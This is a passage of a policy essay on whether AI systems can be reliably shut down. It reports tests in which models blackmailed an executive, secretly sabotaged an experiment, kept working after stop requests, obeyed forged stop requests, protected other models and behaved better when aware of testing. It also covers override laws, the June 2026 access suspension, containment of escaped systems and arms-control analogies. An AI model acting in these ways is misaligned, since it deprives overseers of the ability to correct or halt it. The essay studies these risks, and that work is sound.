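A perfect score means less if a developer has trained the model on the test. In a longer account under the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

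Experiments on the older Sonnet 4 suggest a better approach. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user about the user's own dilemma, worked equally well. Those conversations barely resembled the test, so their benefit is more likely to carry over to other situations.

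Some of the progress still comes from models recognising that they are being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 per cent. The researchers also looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment it had objected to, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs between them. This isn't a fair ranking, because the researchers had refined the scenario partly on Gemini. Secret sabotage matters for shutdown because an operator who believes that a model has obeyed has no reason to switch it off.

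*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the broadest shutdown test so far. The researchers took records of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. They used 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 trials across seven models. Thornley, whose theorems predict that many agents will resist shutdown, is a co-author.

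Agents have a legitimate reason to doubt a shutdown request, because an attacker could have written it. The researchers therefore let the models check a digital signature. With this check available, models did not comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent on records of real developers' work.

The researchers also ran the two standard sets without the signature check and hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the most resistance.

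| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped by a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could verify a request, and it obeyed only one fake, so its 23 per cent was probably caution about who was asking. In a test without signatures, it would look fairly disobedient. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every genuine request, but also most of the fake ones. A model that stops for anybody is easy to switch off, even for an attacker.

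The wording of the request mattered here too. Models were least likely to ignore a message that the task had been cancelled. On the other standard set, a warning about the computing budget led to the most non-compliance, and in one case Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to finish quickly. Most models that failed to comply on the standard tasks kept working without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

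Resistance seems to have fallen, but it is hard to say by how much because the tests differed. Grok 4 resisted in most runs of the maths test even with instructions to comply, while Grok 4.6 ignored at most 0.4 per cent of the requests it could check. In the maths test, a model could tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues instead blocked any further work and recorded only what the model tried to do next. Even a low rate matters when many agents are running. At 0.3 per cent, an operator who told 1,000 agents to stop should expect about three to carry on.

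Developers' reports on their newest models cover misconduct more generally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, and acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, and did so to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

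### Confusion, zeal or a drive to survive

Some of the apparent resistance in these tests comes from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes fell silent, mistaking that for the way to shut down. In the *ShutdownMod* test, 18.5 per cent of the failures on real developers' work were cases where the model agreed to stop but then chose the option to postpone stopping. Clearer instructions and simpler controls should fix most such cases.

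Much of the rest looks like eagerness to finish the task. Models in the maths test complied once they had finished their work. In the developer records, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common reason models gave was that the task came first. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

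People disagree about whether a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is less worrying than one with a survival drive. A commenter on Google DeepMind's study argued that the theory predicts this kind of resistance, since the coffee-fetching argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. In the commenter's view, the models complied because they gave explicit instructions more weight, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a more capable system might find. One of the study's authors replied that the results show only a model protecting the particular task it was given, and aren't evidence that training has produced a general tendency to stay on. The author is right about what the experiment shows, but the commenter's point matters more for human override, because an operator needs the system to stop whatever its reason for continuing.

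There is some evidence that models prefer to keep running for reasons beyond the task. In one version of the blackmail test, the replacement was a better model with the same goals, so the work would have continued, but models still blackmailed the executive. Some reasoned that self-preservation was critical, though others distrusted the replacement's intentions, which is still a concern about the task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that involves no shutdown. Researchers ask a model whether to replace one AI system with another, telling it once that it is the current system and once that it is the candidate. Some models recommended keeping the current system when told they were that system, but replacing it when told they were the candidate, especially when the two performed almost equally well.

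Other findings fit a survival drive less well. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that all seven models in one study acted to protect other models from shutdown when their own operation was not at stake. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI was given a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A habit learned from fiction could still cause harm, but it seems easier to train away than an incentive that comes from having any goal.

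These results don't rule out a survival drive in a model that acquired its own goals during training, because most of the tests supply the goal in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their test begins only when a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as fully compliant.

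## Building an override that people can use in time

A model that obeys every request to stop will still keep running until someone sends one. For an override to work, someone must notice the problem, have the authority to intervene, decide to do so and act, and the action must reach every running copy of the system. If each of these five steps independently worked 90 per cent of the time, the override would work only 59 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, it would work about 95 per cent of the time.

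The steps also have to be quick. The UK's AI Security Institute needed up to about an hour to halt its test, and an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour.

### Noticing and deciding

Monitoring software can raise an alarm faster than a person can, but someone usually has to decide what the alarm means. OpenAI's monitoring worked in June 2026, but the override failed when the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

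One reason to expect such failures is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement. It can lead them to act on a wrong output, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Studies have found that people who trust an automated system more are less likely to notice when it fails. People trust a more accurate system more, so its overseers may become worse at catching its rare mistakes. If an overseer reviews 1,000 actions a day and one is harmful, they can approve everything without looking, be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and get very little feedback suggesting that they should slow down.

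False alarms cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example of a probe monitoring a million actions, fewer than one alarm in a hundred was real. Staff who have dismissed the first 99 may well dismiss the next one too.

People are more likely to use an override in time if the first response is cheap. Stopping a system is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the harm that stopping would prevent. If pausing one agent costs $100 and could prevent $1 million of damage, the operator should pause it whenever that chance is above 0.01 per cent, even if nearly all the pauses turn out to be unnecessary. If switching off a model for all its customers costs $50 million and could prevent $100 million of damage, the operator should be more than 50 per cent sure that the alarm is real. If the only option is to switch everything off, operators will therefore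 tend to act late, because they will reasonably wait for better evidence.

### Legal duties to oversee and to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on use and includes systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that stops them in a safe state. At least two competent people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

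The article requires only that overseers be in a position to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness may not be enough to resist it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, and points out that overseers often can't tell how a model reached its result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether oversight meets the law. One direct check would be to insert known errors into the overseers' work and count how many they catch.

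None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies couldn't show they complied. It adds that a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

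California came close to adopting a more direct requirement in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and describe in detail the conditions for using it. Written conditions would have given staff facing an alarm at night criteria for deciding whether to shut the model down.

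The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model, the model itself and all its derivatives. This covered only copies that the developer controlled, even though the bill listed the escape of a model's weights as a safety incident. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

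The laws in force in 2026 rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. In the EU, obligations specific to general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce them a year later. In September 2026, Newsom moved towards the idea he had vetoed by ordering an expert panel to develop new safety measures, including a kill switch (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*).

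The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that followed OpenAI's disclosure in July, would let the US government order a shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin by limiting access or disabling one capability. The company would carry it out, because the government would have no direct access to its servers.

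Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The July bill partly addresses this by naming an official and listing the triggers. But its emergency powers generally apply to behaviour outside structured testing, so the breach that prompted the bill might not have activated them. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is too slow if the government is supposed to help stop it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes two further bills from September and reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one such measure. None had become law by October.

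### Revoking access, cutting power and licensing chips

Most people use frontier models by sending requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer can stop a model for its customers by refusing those requests, whether or not the model would accept a shutdown. The developer can also block a single account, disable a single capability, or cancel the passwords and permissions that an agent uses to reach other systems. But revoking customers' access doesn't stop copies that the developer is running for itself, as in the internal test where the Hugging Face breach began.

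Cutting power stops every program on a machine, including any that ignores commands, but it also interrupts other users' work. Data centres have batteries and generators for when the grid fails, so someone may have to disconnect those on site too. The model's weights survive in storage, so it can run again once the power returns. Ross Gruetzemacher, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests giving large power facilities a physical shutdown mechanism that no cyberattack could bypass, and requiring two people to authorise a restart.

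Another proposal is to make chips that work only with a renewable licence. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and then runs for a fixed period or number of operations. The issuer stops the chip by not renewing the licence. The advantage over an ordinary off switch is that losing contact with the issuer eventually stops the chip instead of leaving it running. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar arrangement for autonomous robots, enforced in hardware or firmware so that ordinary software can't override it.

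The length of the licence is a compromise. If licences last 30 days and the need to stop arises at a random moment, a chip will run for another 15 days on average. Daily licences reduce this to 12 hours, but an issuer that went offline for more than a day would then stop every chip it licensed, including any that hospitals relied on. Whoever held the signing key could also switch off chips for political reasons, and a thief who copied it could keep unlicensed ones running. Chips sold without the mechanism would be unaffected. (States might also want to track where chips go, as part of checking compliance with a treaty.)

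### The suspension of June 2026

The US government effectively tested access revocation on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

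This took several hours. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It got its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. An agent taking an action every ten seconds could have taken about 1,670 in that time. Other users may have lost access earlier or later, and Anthropic may have spent part of the delay on legal questions, so this is only a rough measure of how fast the company could have acted in an emergency.

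The government was worried about misuse. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though the government lifted the restrictions after working with the company on the evidence and a new filter. The filter blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

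On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a frontier model from its customers within an evening. But it was an easy case, because one company controlled the service, it complied with an order it disagreed with, and neither model resisted being shut down. The order was meant to apply to only some users, and it became a general shutdown only because Anthropic lacked the records to tell them from the rest. Developers who want a more precise override will have to build it in advance.

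### Copies and dependence

A developer can switch off only the copies of a model it controls, not stolen weights or weights it has published. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Her point applies more to small models than to frontier ones, because the largest models for now need specialised hardware, which makes them easier to find.

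Dependence on AI makes people reluctant to use even a working off switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists dependence, distributed systems and the difficulty of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. It also notes that failures could spread among essential institutions that rely on the same models. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt business workflows overnight. Smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on a single model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned after the June order that companies might have built restricted models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which could keep sending requests to those models automatically.

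In June there was an easy substitute. Willison received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order didn't affect. The AI Kill Switch Act could similarly require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. This would make a shutdown much less disruptive, as long as the backup didn't share the fault that caused it. SB 1047 was weaker, requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure but not to arrange a replacement. A hospital or power company could prepare by switching off its main model for a day to find out what stops working.

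### Abuse and mistakes

Whoever can switch off AI systems also has power over the companies that make them and the people who use them. The June order came during a dispute in which Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders had little way to tell whether the order was retaliation, and none of this proves that it was.

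Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* that the government must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations, but that such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism". Anthropic similarly supported a power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law.

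The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of that protection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court. The order would stay in force in the meantime, which is hard to avoid because an emergency power would be of little use if any appeal could suspend it. The listed triggers mostly concern a system's own conduct, so a finding like Amazon's probably would not have met them. But the Act would not by itself stop a government from using export controls again.

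Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes the bill altogether. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the government is very unlikely to use the kill switch in time to stop a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. His point about timing is strong where the government would have to learn of a fast-moving incident from the company. It is weaker against the requirement that developers keep the means to stop their own models, which would be useful even if no official issued an order.

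Even honest officials are likely to make mistakes. An alarm may be false, or a real problem may do less harm than the shutdown would. An attacker could also forge a request, which is a serious risk because some models obeyed many fake ones in the *ShutdownMod* tests. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects against forgery and bad judgement but adds a step that can fail or cause delay. It makes sense to let one person order a brief pause and to require more people for anything large or hard to reverse.

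### When a system is already out of control

If these measures fail, people will need a plan for a system that is already beyond their control. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the system from spreading or acting freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. Containment denies the system the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it depends on.

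He recommends different methods for accidents and for systems that work against their operators. An accident, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, may end once something breaks the connection between them. He therefore proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. They should disconnect the system by default if the breaker itself fails. A hostile system would adapt, so people should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that it worked. He sorts the measures into three classes by severity:

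| Class | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying access to computing | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns across several countries |

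The disruption caused by the measures rises steeply from Class 0 to Class 2. Class 0 measures affect at most about one data centre. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. As a rule, he would use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident approaches the damage the measures would do. An operator deciding whether to pause one agent makes the same comparison, but a false alarm at Class 2 could itself be a catastrophe, so he considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for that class.

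Waiting for certainty also carries risks. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but hasn't yet established backup copies and still depends on computers that people can identify. Targeted measures are most likely to work then. Later, dormant copies might survive containment and start again when the restrictions end, so people would have endured the shutdown without getting rid of the system.

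RAND, an American research organisation, assessed several last-resort options in a 2025 report by Vermeer. As Gruetzemacher summarises it, the options were a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools:

- A complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult to achieve. A partial one could disrupt the system, but the system would probably still be able to spread.
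- An electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion high above the ground can produce, would damage electronics over a wide area. Gruetzemacher puts its effects in Class 2.
- One kind of AI tool would hunt down the escaped system, and another would multiply quickly and compete with it for computing resources. The hunter would probably need to be as free of constraints as its target, which could leave people with two systems to control. Vermeer was unsure whether the competing programs could keep up with a rogue AI.

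None of these is a plan that anyone could rely on. They are mainly an argument for acting earlier, while cheaper measures still work.

Gruetzemacher puts more hope in preparing society to survive a shutdown by securing food and medical supplies and adding backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI system that can weigh its chances might be less inclined to provoke them. He thinks this preparation is politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be optimistic, since he also notes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. His framework doesn't cover how to detect an escaped system or how governments would coordinate against one. The lack of a plan for coordination is serious, because a government that found copies running abroad would have to get other countries' cooperation to stop them or violate those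 countries' sovereignty.

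## What nuclear arms control achieved, and how far the comparison with AI holds

No government can reliably switch off an AI system in another country, which is one reason to agree on limits beforehand. The usual model for such agreements is nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Some writers model AI institutions on nuclear ones, while others treat the nuclear case mainly as a warning.

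### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, when five countries openly had nuclear weapons. Under the bargain summarised in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the other members agreed never to acquire the weapons. In exchange, the five committed to pursuing disarmament and sharing peaceful nuclear technology with members that accept inspection.

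The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. It concentrates on uranium and plutonium, because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the process in detail. It resembles a financial audit. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the material. In 2022 the agency's verification work cost about $150 million.

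Inspectors usually come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. They aim to notice if 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, which is the agency's estimate of what one bomb requires. (Critics think a bomb could need much less.)

A state could try to hide the theft by taking a little from many containers. Suppose it has 100 containers and removes 0.8 kg from each of ten. If inspectors precisely measure 20 containers chosen at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, which is roughly the agency's standard for the most sensitive material. If the state instead took all 8 kg from one container, inspectors would find out by quickly weighing every container.

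An audit checks only what a state has declared. After Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret facilities, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that allows inspectors to visit almost any location in a country, with some qualifications, and to wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors learn where to look mainly from national intelligence agencies. The protocol is voluntary, and many NPT members have not adopted it. The IAEA has little power to punish violations. It reports them to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

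### Test bans and the dispute of 1963

Checking a ban on nuclear tests is easier in some ways, because sensors can detect an explosion from far away. But in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union feared the inspections would be used for espionage.

The two governments spent years arguing about how many inspections to allow. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union later withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". At one point the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed an American ambassador had proposed two to four, but Kennedy wrote to him that the ambassador had said eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States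 was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. Officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical the method would be, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it.

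The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. After 12 days of talks in Moscow, they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force. Its network of about 300 monitoring stations still operates, and detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

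### Mutual inspection under New START

The first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification because the Soviet Union rejected inspectors. It accepted inspectors in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and later for long-range weapons too.

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last of these agreements. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. They told each other where their missiles and bombers were, and each could inspect the other's sites 18 times a year to check. For ten of these inspections, inspectors arrived at short notice at a base with deployed weapons. They could choose one missile and count its warheads, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) explains. The other eight covered sites with only non-deployed systems. Negotiators settled details as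 small as the "two rolls of adhesive tape" inspectors could bring, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

Eighteen visits could cover only a small part of an arsenal. They still discouraged cheating, because the host didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, and because each side could compare what it saw with satellite images and the other's declarations.

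### Successes and failures

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and none acquired them while the NPT barred it from doing so. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty. Nobody is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the IAEA's full safeguards.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. An article in IPG-Journal, a German political magazine, notes that the United States also used diplomatic pressure, sanctions and military action to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Some countries may never have wanted them.

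The worst failures of detection happened outside declared sites. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under ordinary safeguards, and the inspections did not reveal them. Baker reports that the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find such facilities. An opposition group exposed Iran's programme in 2002, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

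Inspectors found early on that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but the response failed. Years of diplomacy did not resolve the discrepancy, and the country left the treaty and built a bomb.

The Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, but it has had few serious tests. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and inspectors found undeclared activity there. The US–Russian inspection treaties have a similarly good record, with one allegation of serious secret cheating, over a Russian missile that broke the 1987 treaty. The United States detected the missile and withdrew from the treaty.

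### Nuclear controls in 2026

New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. US officials still judged that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. They based this judgment on intelligence from satellites and other remote sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

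New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without agreed limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in over 50 years. China was never part of the treaty, and *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) cites an estimate that its arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that any of the three countries will admit the others' inspectors in the near future.

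The NPT remains in force, but its May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

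Strong verification was never the norm. Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), a Uppsala University publication, and independently verified agreements have been declining for thirty years.

### Comparing AI with nuclear technology

Proposals for an AI treaty usually treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that both have civilian and military uses, are expensive and countable, and come from a concentrated supply chain. But nuclear material emits radiation, so detectors can find it at a border. Chips emit nothing similar, so monitors would have to look for the large, energy-intensive data centres that house them.

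A bigger problem is that the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years.

Training an AI model is the counterpart of enriching uranium, which concentrates the kind of uranium atom that a bomb needs. Both happen at industrial sites where the same equipment can do permitted or forbidden work. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is and compare it with the level a weapon requires. There is no equivalent measurement of how dangerous a model is, and the amount of computation used to train it is only a rough guide. The IAEA times its inspections to catch diverted material before anyone can finish a bomb, but discovering a forbidden training run would be too late if somebody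 had already copied the model's weights.

Unlike someone who steals a warhead, someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. New START worked by counting existing weapons, which would make little sense for files. An AI treaty would have to be more like the NPT and prevent dangerous models from being made or spreading.

Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, while private companies build frontier AI models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that these companies can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. But the IAEA has long inspected commercial nuclear plants, and Baker quotes an agency report saying there has been no substantiated case of the agency leaking their secrets. During the NPT negotiations, nuclear-weapon states volunteered their commercial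 plants for inspection to reassure countries that feared a competitive disadvantage. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that commercial AI standards and testing practices are already partly public. That makes them easier to refer to in an agreement than a classified weapons programme.

AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. The *IPG-Journal* article replies that nuclear technology had great civilian value too, and that its civilian and military uses look easy to separate only because states spent half a century building rules to separate them. This is a fair point about the history, but a country can still buy reactor fuel and generate electricity without being able to enrich uranium, so the NPT can offer nuclear power without the means to build a bomb. With AI, the most useful model may be the one a treaty would restrict. The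 nearest equivalent to selling fuel would be letting other countries use a model over the internet without giving them its weights.

Finally, Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does, whereas experts still dispute whether AI could cause a comparable catastrophe. The incidents of summer 2026 did little lasting damage. Many of the works Hatz reviewed count the experts' disagreement against the analogy. But even after Hiroshima, arms control came slowly. Soon after the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the studies Hatz reviewed concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. By Baker's account, serious negotiations began only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, 17 years after Hiroshima, which is a very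 long time in AI development.

### Whether software can be inspected

Some sceptics think the differences rule out an AI treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which, they say, is "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the article. They also expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American law would hold the United States to it.

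Dodge and Hochberg are right that an inspector can't learn what a model is being asked to do by counting chips. Their argument is weaker for the chips themselves. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips through export controls, which also requires tracking where chips go. They acknowledge that enforcement has gaps, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Smuggling would be a serious problem for a treaty, but it is also a problem for export controls.

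The *IPG-Journal* article argues that verification depends more on political will than on whether the thing inspected is a physical object. Many people had doubted that New START could be verified either. After decades of negotiation, the United States and Russia agreed to partial inspections covering some of their most important weapons, not their whole arsenals. Other nuclear states refuse such inspections, although their warheads are just as physical. By the same logic, countries could agree to submit only their most dangerous models for testing. The article also notes that the Chinese company Huawei offered its source code for review when it wanted to sell 5G equipment in Europe, but many countries still turned it down for political reasons.

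Some broader evidence supports this view. AMC Insights scored treaties on how intensively they provide for verification, giving New START 56.84 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Where a treaty's score didn't match the danger of the weapons it covered, the political conditions of the negotiations explained the score better. But this finding compares politics with danger, so it is weaker evidence about physical form.

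The 1963 test ban suggests that the physical form of what a treaty controls matters a good deal. That summer, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests they could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which required inspectors. Their political will was the same in both cases, but banning underground tests demanded more of it. By 1987 they had enough to let inspectors into missile sites. An AI treaty might demand still more, because a data centre can hold commercial and military secrets alongside the evidence an inspector needs. Daley fears a vicious circle in which states restrict access to protect those secrets, the restrictions create doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access.

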